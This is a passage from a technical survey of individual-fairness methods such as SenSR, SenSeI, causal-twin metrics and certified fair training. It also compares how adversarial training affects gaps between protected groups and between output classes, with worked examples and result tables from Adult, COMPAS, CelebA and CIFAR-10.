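$$d(x,x')^2=(x-x')^\top(I-S)(x-x'),$$

where the matrix $S$ projects onto the sensitive directions. Two people who differ only along those directions are at distance zero. The weighted metric of Yeom and Fredrikson handles each feature separately, whereas this one can ignore a combination of features, and so can cover a proxy that spans several of them.

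Training then solves a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,W(Q,D)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $Q$ is a hypothetical population that the algorithm makes by moving the people in $D$. The Wasserstein distance $W(Q,D)$ is the lowest average cost of turning $D$ into $Q$, where moving a person from $x$ to $x'$ has cost $d(x,x')^2$ and changing a label has infinite cost. The populations within distance $\varepsilon$ form a Wasserstein ball around the data. Moves along sensitive directions have zero cost, so the budget $\varepsilon$ restricts only the other changes. Because $\varepsilon$ limits the average cost, a few people may account for most of it.

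A duality theorem reduces the search over populations to a separate search for each person, with a price $\lambda$ on distance. The algorithm repeats three steps on small batches of data:

1. For each person $x_i$ with label $y_i$, search for the record $x$ that maximises $\ell(f_\theta(x),y_i)-\lambda\, d(x,x_i)^2$. This is the inner step.
2. Raise $\lambda$ if the average cost of the moves exceeds $\varepsilon$, and lower it if the cost is below $\varepsilon$.
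3. Update the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the moved records, keeping the original labels. This is the outer step.

In practice, the inner search first moves each record along the sensitive directions alone and then makes a small adjustment in all directions.

Yurochkin and colleagues prove that if some model of the chosen kind has a low loss on every population in the ball, then an auditor who moves new people to comparable records can raise the trained model's average loss only a little. The margin of error shrinks as the training set grows and widens with errors in a learned metric. The guarantee covers only the average, so it allows large violations for a few people.

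### A two-feature example

Suppose each applicant has two features. The first, $x_1$, runs from −1 to 1 and is the sensitive direction, with most of group A near 1 and most of group B near −1. The second, $x_2$, is a test score. The model's log-odds of a yes are $x_1+2x_2$, so a qualified applicant at (1, 0.5) has log-odds of 2, which is a probability of 88.1%.

The algorithm looks for a comparable record on which the model does worse. Moving the applicant to (−1, 0.5) incurs no penalty because only $x_1$ changes. The move lowers the probability of a yes to 50%. The outer step then updates the weights on this moved record. The table compares the result with an ordinary training step on the original record, using logistic loss and a step size of 1.

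| | Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Chance of a yes at (1, 0.5) | Chance of a yes at (−1, 0.5) | Test score needed at $x_1=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.00 and 2.00 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| After an ordinary step | 1.12 and 2.06 | 89.6% | 47.8% | 0.54 |
| After a SenSR step | 0.50 and 2.25 | 83.5% | 65.1% | 0.22 |

The ordinary step increases the weight on $x_1$, because this qualified applicant has a high $x_1$. The SenSR step halves that weight, and the decision boundary turns towards the horizontal, where everyone would need the same test score. For an unqualified applicant, the algorithm moves the record the other way, towards $x_1=1$, and the update again reduces the weight.

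If these steps continue, the weight on $x_1$ goes to zero. At each applicant's worst-case position, $x_1$ shifts the log-odds towards the wrong answer by its full weight, so any weight on it raises the worst-case loss. This is true even if $x_1$ helps to predict who is qualified. It is also true if $\varepsilon$ is zero, because moves along $x_1$ don't count towards $\varepsilon$. The user therefore has no setting that keeps some of the weight.

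### Penalising a change in output

Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, found the same behaviour in a simulation with a small neural network, where SenSR gave a horizontal boundary at every value of $\varepsilon$, including zero. Their alternative, SenSeI, trains on the original records and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\rho\,R(f_\theta).$$

The penalty $R$ is the largest average change in the model's output that can result from shifting people's inputs by an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The penalty does not depend on labels, so it measures only whether comparable people get similar outputs.

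In the two-feature example, moving an applicant from $x_1=1$ to $x_1=-1$ changes the log-odds by twice the weight $w_1$. If the penalty is $\rho$ times the squared change, it equals $4\rho w_1^2$, and training trades this off against whatever $x_1$ adds to accuracy. Setting $\rho=0$ gives ordinary training, and as $\rho$ grows the weight shrinks gradually towards zero. Training a model at each of several values of $\rho$ therefore gives a range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, which SenSR cannot provide.

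Because $R$ is an average, it can be low even when the changes for some people are large. If the average change in the probability of a yes is 0.02, the probability could change by 0.10 or more for up to a fifth of people.

### Results on income, occupation and toxicity

Yurochkin and colleagues ran every method on the same ten random splits of Adult. They measured consistency by editing test records. One measure is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when "husband" is changed to "wife" in their record, or the reverse. Another is the share whose prediction is the same for all four combinations of sex and race. Their group gap is the root mean square of the gaps in true-positive and true-negative rates. In the hiring example of the first section, where those gaps are 20 and 10 points, it would be 15.8 points.

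The table gives percentages, with standard errors. "Projection" removes the sensitive directions from the data before ordinary training. Yurochkin and Sun copied the earlier results for comparison and reported no measure of spread for their own.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistent for husband and wife | Consistent for sex and race | Group gap by sex | Group gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
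| Ordinary training | 82.9 ± 0.1 | 84.8 ± 0.8 | 86.5 ± 0.4 | 17.9 ± 0.4 | 8.9 ± 0.3 |
| Projection | 82.7 ± 0.1 | 86.8 ± 0.5 | 100 | 14.5 ± 0.4 | 6.4 ± 0.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 80.7 ± 0.2 | 84.1 ± 1.2 | 8.2 ± 0.5 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |
| SenSR | 78.9 ± 0.3 | 93.4 ± 1.2 | 98.4 ± 0.0 | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 5.5 ± 0.3 |
| SenSeI, $\rho=40$ | 76.8 | 94.5 | 96.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

SenSR reduced the sex gap by 11.1 points and raised husband-and-wife consistency by 8.6 points, but it lowered balanced accuracy by 4.0 points, about an eighth of the ordinary model's advantage over a constant classifier. SenSeI lowered balanced accuracy by 6.1 points, nearly a fifth of that advantage. Its sex gap was 2.5 points smaller than SenSR's, but its race gap was about the same.

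Whether SenSR is worth the lost accuracy depends on which kind of fairness the user wants. Someone who cares only about the group gap could get most of the benefit from adversarial debiasing, which targets that gap directly. It reduced the gap by 9.7 points, compared with SenSR's 11.1, and lost 1.4 points of balanced accuracy, about a third of SenSR's loss. But it made predictions less consistent for individuals than ordinary training did.

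A model trained on projected data cannot respond to the sensitive directions at all, so its sex-and-race consistency is 100%. Its gap by sex was still 14.5 points, only 3.4 points below that of ordinary training. The rest of SenSR's improvement must come from something else, possibly its small budget for moves in other directions, which also makes the model less sensitive to useful features. Yurochkin and colleagues report the gaps but not each group's own rates, so their results cannot rule out levelling down.

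Yurochkin and Sun also tested two text tasks, with ten random splits each. One was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short online biography, and the other was to classify comments as toxic or not. They compared SenSeI with ordinary training, SenSR and counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises differences between the model's outputs for a text and for a copy with an identity term swapped.

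For occupations, consistency is the share of biographies whose prediction stays the same when male and female names and pronouns are swapped, and the group measure is the root mean square gap in true-positive rates between men and women. For toxicity, consistency is the share of comments whose prediction is the same for all 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "straight", and the group measure is the standard deviation of balanced accuracy across nine identity groups. Yurochkin and Sun do not say whether their ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors.

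| Task and method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency | Group measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, ordinary training | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 94.2 ± 0.1 | 12.0 ± 0.4 |
| Occupation, SenSR | 84.2 ± 0.3 | 97.6 ± 0.1 | 8.7 ± 0.4 |
| Occupation, SenSeI | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 8.6 ± 0.5 |
| Occupation, logit pairing | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 97.4 ± 0.1 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| Toxicity, ordinary training | 80.7 ± 0.2 | 62.1 ± 1.4 | 4.4 ± 0.3 |
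| Toxicity, SenSR | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 72.9 ± 4.4 | 3.6 ± 0.2 |
| Toxicity, SenSeI | 79.1 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 4.3 | 3.5 ± 0.3 |
| Toxicity, logit pairing | 79.5 ± 0.6 | 76.3 ± 4.8 | 3.8 ± 0.3 |

In the occupation task, SenSeI raised consistency by 3.5 points and cut the gap by 3.4 with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy, which changed by 0.1. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender kept the model from relying on accidental links between gender and occupation. In the toxicity task, SenSeI raised consistency by 15.2 points and lowered balanced accuracy by 1.6, but the group measure improved by only 0.9. The three fair methods are too close to rank on either task, and SenSeI's one-point lead over logit pairing in toxicity consistency is well within the spread.

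The choice of sensitive directions affected the results of an experiment on the sentiment of words, also with ten random splits. The ordinary model rated names common among white Americans as far more positive than names common among African Americans, with a gap of 7.01 in average log-odds. SenSR, using directions learned from baby names, reduced the gap to 0.30, while accuracy went from 95% to 94%, each ± 1. Robust training with ordinary distance, which doesn't use sensitive directions, left a gap of 3.88. When Yurochkin and colleagues used the test names themselves as the sensitive directions, the gap fell further, to 0.11. But the model then did worse on a check that involved no names, which they call fairness over-fitting. The difference in sentiment between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" was 1.11, compared with 0.23 when the directions came from baby names.

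### Causal twins

SenSR's metric treats two applicants from different groups with the same test score as alike. That may be the wrong comparison if group membership affects the score, for instance by affecting which schools people can attend. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) builds the metric from a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each feature as a function of its causes plus noise. The method constructs a person's twin by changing the protected attribute and recomputing every feature that depends on it. Twins are at distance zero, and everyone close to a person or to one of their twins counts as similar to that person.

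Suppose, in the two-feature example, that $x_1$ marks group membership and that moving from group B to group A raises the test score by 0.5. The twin of the applicant at (1, 0.5) is then at (−1, 0). A model with weights 0 and 2, which ignores $x_1$, gives the applicant a 73% chance of a yes and the twin a 50% chance. A linear model treats twins alike only if the total effect of group membership on its output is zero, counting both the direct effect and the effect through the test score. Weights of −0.5 and 2 meet this condition and give both twins a 62% chance. Someone has to decide before training which metric is fairer, because under the causal metric the model must use group membership to offset its effect on the score, while under SenSR's metric it must not use group membership at all.

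Ehyaei and colleagues tested a penalty based on this metric, called CAPIFY, with 100 seeds. They measured the share of people for whom some similar person gets the opposite decision. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty cut this share from 21% to 7% on Adult and from 21% to 6% on COMPAS. These drops are large relative to the standard deviation, which averaged 2.8 points for CAPIFY and 3.8 for the other methods. Adversarial training on the perturbed twins did not help on Adult, where the share was 23%.

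The loss in accuracy is harder to judge. Ehyaei and colleagues describe accuracy as slightly lower than with ordinary training, but they plot it in a bar chart without numbers, and their main results don't report gaps between groups. They assume the causal graph is known. Because the same equations define similarity in both training and testing, a mistake in them would not show up in these results.

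### Certified training

None of these methods guarantees that every individual gets fair treatment. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for a guarantee over all possible inputs. Their definition is stricter than SenSR's in one way, because it requires every person's prediction to stay the same when only the sensitive features change. Proving this for a trained network is difficult. They cite an earlier study that tried to verify 25 trained classifiers, proved 19 of them unfair and reached no verdict on the other six.

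They solve this by starting with a fair network and keeping it fair. They give the network small random weights and run a verifier on it, which took between 2 and 38 minutes on six datasets. This is possible because the network has learned almost nothing. Its accuracy was 75.4% on Adult and 55.6% on COMPAS, close to a constant classifier's. During training, they use randomised response, a survey technique that sometimes replaces a person's true answer with a random one. With two groups, the algorithm keeps the recorded group with probability $e^\gamma/(e^\gamma+1)$ and switches it otherwise. It chooses $\gamma$ so that the updates that would make the network respond to the attribute average to zero.

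Zhang and Sun report that the trained models were fair in tests and accurate, and that training was much faster than running a verifier throughout. The proof is weaker than the word "certified" suggests, because it shows only that an update preserves fairness in expectation and for small steps, and it bounds the chance of a large deviation without excluding one. The definition also doesn't cover proxies, so a network that never receives the sensitive features satisfies it automatically, even if it can infer them from neighbourhood or occupation.

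### When invariance leaves the group gap in place

This leaves open whether a model that ignores the protected attribute also has smaller gaps between groups. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face photos, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators discarded poor edits, which left 230 pairs from CelebA and 144 from LFW. Counterfactual disparity is the share of pairs in which the two images get different predictions. The group gap is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, measured on the full original test sets.

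Jung and colleagues also built a biased version of CIFAR-10 in which they control every correlation. The task is to distinguish five of the ten categories from the other five. Gaussian noise serves as the protected attribute and appears in 80% of the images in one class and 20% in the other. A contrast change mostly occurs together with the noise but is not caused by it.

The table gives means and standard deviations over four seeds, in percent. Counterfactual pairing penalises the squared difference between the model's outputs for an image and its edited copy, much as logit pairing does for text.

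| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 78.0 ± 0.9 | 17.9 ± 2.4 | 27.5 ± 2.7 |
| Biased CIFAR-10, counterfactual pairing | 75.3 ± 1.9 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 33.2 ± 7.6 |
| Biased CIFAR-10, SenSeI | 77.2 ± 0.8 | 16.3 ± 1.2 | 24.2 ± 1.7 |
| Biased CIFAR-10, distillation | 78.5 ± 0.7 | 2.9 ± 0.2 | 7.3 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 10.3 ± 1.3 | 47.1 ± 5.6 |
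| CelebA, counterfactual pairing | 94.1 ± 0.1 | 2.5 ± 1.3 | 51.0 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA, SenSeI | 95.3 ± 0.3 | 8.0 ± 0.6 | 52.3 ± 5.3 |
| CelebA, distillation | 93.1 ± 0.5 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 13.2 ± 1.3 |
| LFW, ordinary training | 90.9 ± 0.3 | 18.1 ± 1.9 | 7.7 ± 0.5 |
| LFW, counterfactual pairing | 89.8 ± 0.9 | 9.2 ± 0.6 | 8.7 ± 1.4 |
| LFW, SenSeI | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 16.1 ± 3.7 | 9.2 ± 1.4 |
| LFW, distillation | 89.3 ± 0.5 | 7.9 ± 0.9 | 1.9 ± 0.7 |

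On the biased CIFAR-10, counterfactual pairing removed almost nine tenths of the counterfactual disparity and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The group gap rose by 5.8 points, but with a standard deviation of 7.6 over four seeds, that rise could easily be chance. The increases on CelebA and LFW are also small relative to their spread. The gap therefore did not narrow on any of these datasets, but the evidence that it widened is weak.

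Jung and colleagues explain this by a second attribute that is correlated with the protected one but not caused by it. For faces, they use hair length. Editing a photo to change a person's apparent sex doesn't change the hair, so a model can ignore sex and still rely on hair. They prove that, for a counterfactually fair classifier, the gap between groups with the same true label is at most how much its predictions can change with the second attribute. When they edited hair length in 160 CelebA photos, the prediction changed for 15.3% of them with ordinary training and for 20.4% with counterfactual pairing. They presume that a model that can no longer use one easy cue relies more on another.

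Their remedy, the distillation method in the table, uses the ordinary model as a teacher. The new model learns to give a photo and its edited copy the same internal representation, the average of the teacher's representations of the two. It therefore learns to ignore sex while keeping the teacher's weaker reliance on hair. On CelebA, the prediction changed with hair length for only 10.9% of photos, and the group gap fell from 47.1 to 13.2 points while accuracy fell by 2.4 points. On the biased CIFAR-10, the gap fell by 20 points with no loss of accuracy. The results depend heavily on the teacher, since the gap on CelebA was 34.5 points when the teacher was a model trained with counterfactual pairing.

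The same reasoning applies to tabular data. If a model depends only on what remains of a record after the sensitive directions are removed, the limit that Gitiaux and Rangwala use for representations applies to that remainder. For example, if the best possible predictor can guess the group from the remainder with a balanced accuracy of 0.70, a perfectly invariant model could still have a demographic-parity gap as large as 40 points. The same limit holds for the equal-opportunity gap, with the predictor's balanced accuracy measured only among qualified people.

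## Ordinary adversarial training and gaps between groups

SenSR and related methods start from a list of directions along which a record may change without affecting the decision. Ordinary adversarial training needs no such list because it allows a small change to any feature and treats all features alike. It does not consider anyone's sex or race. The resulting model resists small perturbations, but its gaps between protected groups are not necessarily smaller.

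### What the training penalises

As the first section explained, projected gradient descent (PGD) training searches for a harmful perturbation in small steps and then updates the model on the perturbed record. Each step of the search moves every feature by the same amount $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big),$$

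where $\Pi$ brings any feature that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its recorded value back to that limit.

In the two-feature example from the previous section, ordinary adversarial training increases the model's reliance on a proxy for group. The model's log-odds of a yes are $x_1+2x_2$, where $x_1$ mostly reveals the applicant's group and $x_2$ is a test score. With a limit of 0.1 per feature, the search moves a qualified applicant from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4), which lowers the probability of a yes from 88.1% to 84.6%. The update then raises the weight on $x_1$ from 1.00 to 1.14, compared with 1.12 after an ordinary training step and 0.50 after a SenSR step. The limit is too small to move the applicant close to the other group, so the model still learns that a high $x_1$ goes with being qualified.

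For any linear model, the worst permitted change lowers the log-odds of the right answer by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This reduction is the same for everyone, and in the example it is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on that sum. It discourages the model from using weak features, whether or not they are proxies, but a proxy that predicts the label well can keep its weight.

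### Adult on clean and attacked data

Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on Adult. For each seed, they used 27,132 people for training and 9,045 for testing. They trained each model in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially, and adversarially with a parity budget, which limits the difference between the average scores of men and women. The table gives results on clean data in percent, with the gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means men have the higher rate. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

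| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | True-positive rate, men | True-positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5 | 19.0 | 12.2 ± 4.8 | 61.6 | 49.4 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0 | 18.5 | 17.3 ± 4.3 | 57.6 | 40.2 |
| Logistic, adversarial with budget | 69.1 | 9.1 | −3.0 ± 4.4 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3 | 18.6 | 8.0 ± 4.6 | 65.2 | 57.2 |
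| Network, adversarial | 77.5 | 18.3 | 8.7 ± 4.9 | 63.5 | 54.7 |
| Network, adversarial with budget | 74.3 | 10.0 | −8.7 ± 5.4 | 52.3 | 61.0 |

Ordinary adversarial training narrowed the demographic-parity gap of the logistic regression by 0.5 points and lowered its balanced accuracy by 2.4 points. For the network, the gap narrowed by 0.3 points and balanced accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The equal-opportunity gap of the logistic regression widened by about five points, because the share of high-earning women it identified fell by nine points and the share of high-earning men fell by four.

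The design of the attack may explain this. Rivas and Frank perturbed only the six numerical fields, such as age, years of education and capital gains, so the penalty applies to the weights for those fields but not to those for the categorical fields. The categorical fields include relationship, whose values "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex. A model that comes to rely more on such fields could easily treat women worse. Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation.

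The standard deviations of the equal-opportunity gap are large, but they mostly reflect differences between splits, which affect both training methods alike. In Rivas and Frank's results for each seed under their strongest attack, the gap was 0.9 to 3.8 points wider after adversarial training than after ordinary training in all six comparisons (two models, three seeds).

Adversarial training largely stopped the demographic-parity gap from growing under attack. The strongest attack, which moved each numerical field by up to 0.3 standard deviations, widened the gap by 4.9 points for the ordinary logistic regression and 5.6 for the ordinary network, but by only 0.7 and 0.6 after adversarial training. This is a good result given that training moved each field by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The nominal limit in training was also 0.3, but training took only ten steps of 0.01 from the original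 record.

The attack widens the gap because it reverses 18.9% of the ordinary logistic regression's correct predictions for men but only 6.3% for women. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call such a difference robustness bias. They point out that two classifiers can have the same accuracy as each other on every group while one of them leaves a particular group much closer to the decision boundary, so measures based on outputs alone miss the problem. They found less robust subgroups in almost every combination of image dataset and network that they tested.

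After adversarial training, the attack reversed 3.3% of the correct predictions for men and 0.7% for women, so the difference between the groups fell from 12.5 points to 2.6. This reduction matters where people have a reason to manipulate their records, or where the records contain errors that affect predictions as an attack would. Where the records are accurate, the figures for clean data apply.

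### Adding a parity budget

Rivas and Frank had to target the clean gap directly to narrow it. Their budget $\tau$ limits the squared difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women, measured on attacked training records. At $\tau=0.015$, the averages may differ by at most $\sqrt{0.015}$, or about 12 percentage points. After each pass through the data, the algorithm increases the weight on the constraint if the model exceeds the budget. The constraint applies to average probabilities, so it does not guarantee a limit on the gap in yes-or-no decisions.

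At this setting the gap in decisions fell by about half, to 9.1 points for logistic regression and 10.0 for the network. Balanced accuracy was 4.9 and 3.2 points lower than with plain adversarial training, and 7.3 and 4.0 points lower than with ordinary training. The loss relative to ordinary training is more than a quarter of the ordinary logistic regression's advantage over a constant classifier and a seventh of the network's.

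Rivas and Frank emphasise that the constrained models were still 3.2 and 8.3 points more accurate than ordinary ones, but this was under the strongest attack. The ordinary logistic regression was more accurate than the constrained version on clean data and under attacks of 0.1 and 0.2.

The budget also reversed the average equal-opportunity gap. The formula from the first section, which splits the demographic-parity gap into three parts, helps to explain why. In these data about 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, so the formula becomes

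$$\text{gap} = 0.31\,(\mathrm{TPR}_M-\mathrm{TPR}_W) + 0.69\,(\mathrm{FPR}_M-\mathrm{FPR}_W) + 0.20\,(\mathrm{TPR}_W-\mathrm{FPR}_W),$$

where $M$ stands for men and $W$ for women. Applying it to the network's published group rates on clean data gives the following parts, in percentage points and subject to rounding.

| Training of the network | From true-positive rates | From false-positive rates | From shares of high earners | Total gap |
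|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial | 2.7 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| Adversarial with budget | −2.7 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

More than half of the original gap comes from the different shares of high earners among men and women, and the budget did not reduce that part. The total could fall below about 11 points only if one of the other parts became negative, which happened because the model identified high-earning women more often than high-earning men. With the tightest budget, 0.005, the network's demographic-parity gap was 4.1 points, but its equal-opportunity gap was 21.6 points in women's favour and its balanced accuracy was 69.9%. The budget at which the sign changes is uncertain because it differed between models and seeds.

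Much of the narrowing came from treating men worse, which is known as levelling down. Compared with plain adversarial training, the logistic regression's rate of positive predictions fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by 1.0 for women, so the fall for men accounted for about 90% of the narrowing. For the network, the rate fell by 6.4 points for men and rose by 1.8 for women, so the fall for men accounted for 78%.

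The comparison with ordinary training is even less favourable for logistic regression. The constrained model identified 41.8% of high-earning men, down from 61.6% with the ordinary model, and 44.8% of high-earning women, down from 49.4%. Constraining the network raised the true-positive rate for women from 57.2% to 61.0% but lowered it for men from 65.2% to 52.3%. Reporting only the demographic-parity gap would make the two constrained models look almost equally good.

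Rivas and Frank name two controls that they did not run: ordinary training with the same parity constraint, and adversarial training with a fixed rather than adjustable weight on fairness. Without the first, it is unclear whether adversarial training contributed to the smaller gap on clean data. Adversarial training alone narrowed the gap by half a point or less, so the parity constraint probably caused nearly all of the reduction.

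### When resisting attacks on accuracy also protects fairness

An attacker could also choose perturbations that widen the gap between groups instead of causing errors. Chai and Wang (2023) compare the two kinds of attack in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*. An attack on accuracy lowers the scores of qualified people and raises those of unqualified people. An attack on demographic parity raises every score in the group with the higher average and lowers every score in the other. In the hiring example, where group A has the higher rate, the two attacks combine as follows.

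| | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Opposite directions (40 people) | Both raise the score (60 people) |
| Group B | Both lower the score (20 people) | Opposite directions (80 people) |

The attacks agree for 80 of the 200 applicants, and for them a model that resists attacks on accuracy also resists attacks on fairness. For the other 120, Chai and Wang rely on a theorem. Take a qualified applicant in group A whom the model shortlists. They prove that an accuracy attack can change this person's score by no more than a fairness attack can change the score of a similar applicant in group B, plus a term that grows with the distance between the two applicants. The theorem is therefore useful only where people in one group have close counterparts in the other. The proof also approximates the model as linear over each small step.

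Chai and Wang's bound on the attacked gap, measured in average scores, explains the results on Adult:

$$\text{attacked gap}\;\le\;\text{clean gap}+\text{average change in A's scores}+\text{average change in B's scores}.$$

Adversarial training shrinks the last two terms because it makes scores harder to move, but it has no direct effect on the clean gap. A model's accuracy and fairness can therefore both become more robust while the model remains as unfair on clean data as it was before.

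Chai and Wang ran experiments on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and the celebrity photos of CelebA. In one example from CelebA, a small perturbation raised the gap in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 3 points to 86. Networks with a fairness adjustment but no adversarial training lost their fairness quickly under attack, adversarially trained networks held up better, and networks with both did best. Chai and Wang present most of these results as charts from a single data partition, so it is unclear how large the improvement is relative to chance variation. For each dataset, they used the largest training perturbation at which training still converged, which ranged from 0.005 on COMPAS to 0.2 on Adult.

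*On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same two researchers and two others, starts from the same warning that a model can look fair but have large gaps between groups after imperceptible changes to the features.

Two other studies of Adult seem to conflict on whether adversarial training helps. According to Rivas and Frank, Sooksatra and Rivas found in 2021 that adversarial training can increase a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds. The newer logistic regression results fit that finding. On clean data, the sum of the logistic regression model's gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates rose from 20.4 to 25.3 points after adversarial training, while the network's sum hardly changed.

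Delobelle and colleagues reported improvements, but their system also trains the network to hide which group each person belongs to. The table gives their results in percent and percentage points, with a spread where they report one.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 17.3 | 9.6 |
| Adult, hiding the group only | 61.2 ± 1.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
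| Adult, combined system | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 3.1 | 17.9 |
| German Credit, ordinary | 70.5 ± 6.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| German Credit, hiding the group only | 71.0 ± 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| German Credit, combined system | 73.0 ± 6.2 | 0.6 | 17.5 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 71.5 | 46.6 | 44.9 |
| COMPAS, hiding the group only | 56.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| COMPAS, combined system | 79.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

On German Credit, the improvements are too small to distinguish from chance. The accuracy gain of 2.5 points is less than half the reported spread, and the demographic-parity gap was already below 2 points.

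On COMPAS, the system removed almost the whole gap and raised accuracy by 8 points. Improvements this large need a careful check, and Delobelle and colleagues report no spread for them. They describe the target as a new offence within two years, but they also say that the network predicts the COMPAS tool's own risk score, which they then cut at 4, so it is unclear what the 79.4% measures. They also repeat their procedure until fairness and accuracy improve, which would favour good results if they measured the improvement on test data.

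On Adult, the system behaved much like Rivas and Frank's parity budget. The demographic-parity gap fell by 14 points, but the equal-opportunity gap nearly doubled. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points, which is more than a quarter of the ordinary network's accuracy advantage over a constant classifier.

Adding adversarial examples to the group-hiding network raised its accuracy on all three datasets, by 20 points on Adult. But Delobelle and colleagues did not test the adversarial examples without the group-hiding component.

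Delobelle and colleagues also generated their adversarial examples by attacking a different model, a support vector machine that approximates the network. Rivas and Frank trained a network in a similar way as a control, using a fixed set of perturbed records generated from an ordinary model. The resulting network had a balanced accuracy of 78.6% on clean data and 4.5% under the strongest attack, against 74.2% for PGD training. Training on adversarial examples from another model can therefore leave a network with almost no robustness. Delobelle and colleagues did not measure whether their network was robust.

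### Gaps between output classes

Many papers on "fairness" in adversarial training are about a different gap, the one between the categories being classified. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared the categories of CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each. The table gives error rates in percent. Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every image in all four categories shown.

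| Category | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

On clean images, the accuracy gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 points to 28.7. Cats, already the hardest of these categories, lost the most accuracy and gained the least robustness.

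Xu and colleagues explain this with two bell curves. Suppose one class is compact, with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the other is spread out, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The classes are equally common, and the model predicts the spread-out class for any value above a cut-off. An attacker can shift each case by up to 0.3. The table shows three ways to choose the cut-off. The last column gives the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly but would get wrong after a shift of 0.3.

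| Cut-off chosen to give | Cut-off | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class | Average error | Correct but easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors on clean data | 0.24 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.48 | 6.9% | 39.8% | 23.4% | 5.4% |
| Equal errors in both classes | −0.33 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 7.7% |

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the compact class, where many examples lie close together and a small shift would change many predictions. The average error rises by only 0.4 points, but the gap between the classes grows from 24 points to 33.

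Later work confirmed the pattern and tried to reduce it. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022) reports that training with a larger perturbation limit widens the gaps in accuracy under attack. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) say the problem persists despite several methods that give harder classes more weight or a different perturbation limit. They instead made the training labels less certain for easy classes and more certain for hard ones. For one network, accuracy under attack on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, with no loss on average.

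An output class is what the model predicts, and members of a protected group may belong to any class. If a model predicts income, a method that equalises its errors between high and low earners does not necessarily equalise them between men and women. Researchers often blur this distinction. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) defines fairness by groups such as age bands, but relies on results about classes to argue that adversarial training harms it.

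Gaps between classes and gaps between groups can still be connected, because one class may be harder to predict and a protected group may do especially badly within it. On Adult, high earners are the rarer and harder class. After adversarial training, the logistic regression's false-positive rates changed by 0.2 points or less for both men and women, so nearly all of the lost accuracy was on high earners. Accuracy fell more for high-earning women than for high-earning men.

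### What fairness constraints do to robustness

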